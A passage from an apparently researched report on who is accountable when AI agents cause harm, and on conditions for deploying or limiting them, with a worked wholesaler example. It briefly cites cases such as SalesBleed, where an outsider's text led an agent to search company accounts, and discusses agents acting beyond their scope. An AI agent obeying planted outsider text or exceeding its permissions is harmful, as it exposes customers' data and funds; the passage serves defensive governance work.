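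Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, goes further than most vendors in holding the organisation that switched on an agent accountable for any harm it causes. He told Zorz that "the vendor is never the answer". Within the organisation, he would hold the business leader who approved the agent responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the agent's limits. He points to financial regulators in the UK and Australia that expect a named person to be accountable. Illumio sells to organisations that deploy agents, so it benefits if they accept responsibility. "Never" is probably too strong, since a contract might make the vendor pay for some losses.

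Nandakumara also says that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". This is a good argument for safe defaults, even if the customer is legally responsible. A vendor can restrict the default permissions once, and the change will apply to every new customer. Some agents then won't work until the customer grants a missing permission, but the customer will notice that immediately and may never notice an excessive permission.

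A third group thinks both sides overstate how new the problem is. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. That view suits companies that sell tools for managing data and permissions. The government agencies also lend it some support, because they want companies to handle AI security within their existing cyber security work.

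The published cases support this view only in part. AgentCore's default role was too broad, a common problem with cloud roles, and the Copilot Studio agents that used their makers' credentials had a familiar problem with shared access. But the administrator's access in AppOmni's ServiceNow test was appropriate, and an enquiry form like the one in SalesBleed can't normally search a company's accounts. Inherited access explains how much damage an agent could do, but not why a stranger's text could make the agent do it.

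### When to stop and when to limit a release

The company buying the agents has to decide whether to switch them on, however the argument about responsibility turns out. A useful rule is to wait if a safeguard is missing, unless the company can restrict the agents enough that they no longer need the safeguard. In that case, a limited release is reasonable.

Five unmet conditions should stop deployment:

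1. Every agent has a named owner. Nandakumara would also keep an agent without one out of production.
2. The company knows which agents can call one another, and has turned off every connection that no task needs.
3. No agent has a role or shared credential that lets it control unrelated agents or read their data.
4. A fixed rule or an informed person checks every action that the company can't undo, and the agent can't bypass that check.
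5. The company has tested how long it takes to cut off an agent's access, and the result meets its target.

The fourth and fifth conditions apply to each agent separately, so an agent that only sorts tickets doesn't need to wait for a check on payments. The conditions don't include a low attack success rate, because no practical number of tests can rule out a successful attack.

Other gaps justify a limited release, provided that a specific restriction makes up for each one.

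| What is missing | Restriction until the company has it |
|---|---|
| A log that traces actions through every agent | Only actions that staff can find and undo; no payments |
| A separate, narrow token for each task | Narrow fixed roles, with a person approving every change |
| Enough varied attack tests | Requests and data from staff only, with no text from outsiders |
| Safety test results from the vendor | The buyer's own tests first, using invented records |
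| Reliable alerts | Few enough tasks for someone to read the log every day |

A company with several of these gaps has to apply all the corresponding restrictions, and the agents may then no longer save time. In that case, a fixed workflow is probably better. Each limited release should also have an end date and a list of results that would justify expanding it, or it will gradually become permanent.

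This rule lets agents work with customer records, so it is looser than a strict reading of the agencies' guidance, but it is stricter than common practice. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, only 11% of respondents said their systems automatically block an agent's action when it goes beyond its scope, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry. Logging alone would not satisfy the fourth condition, because the payment or email would already have been sent.

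Suppose the wholesaler has named an owner for every agent, removed unnecessary connections, narrowed the roles and run enough attack tests to let the agents read customers' tickets, but does not yet have a separate token for each task. It could release the ticket reader and records editor with the support manager approving every address change, and hold the first shipment to each new address until someone has called the customer. It could limit the mail sender to sending a standard notice to the email address on file, because nobody can recall an email. The invoice payer should stay off, because it missed its five-minute target for revoking access. Without the invoice payer, the agents have 10 permissions instead of 13, and none of them can approve or release a payment.
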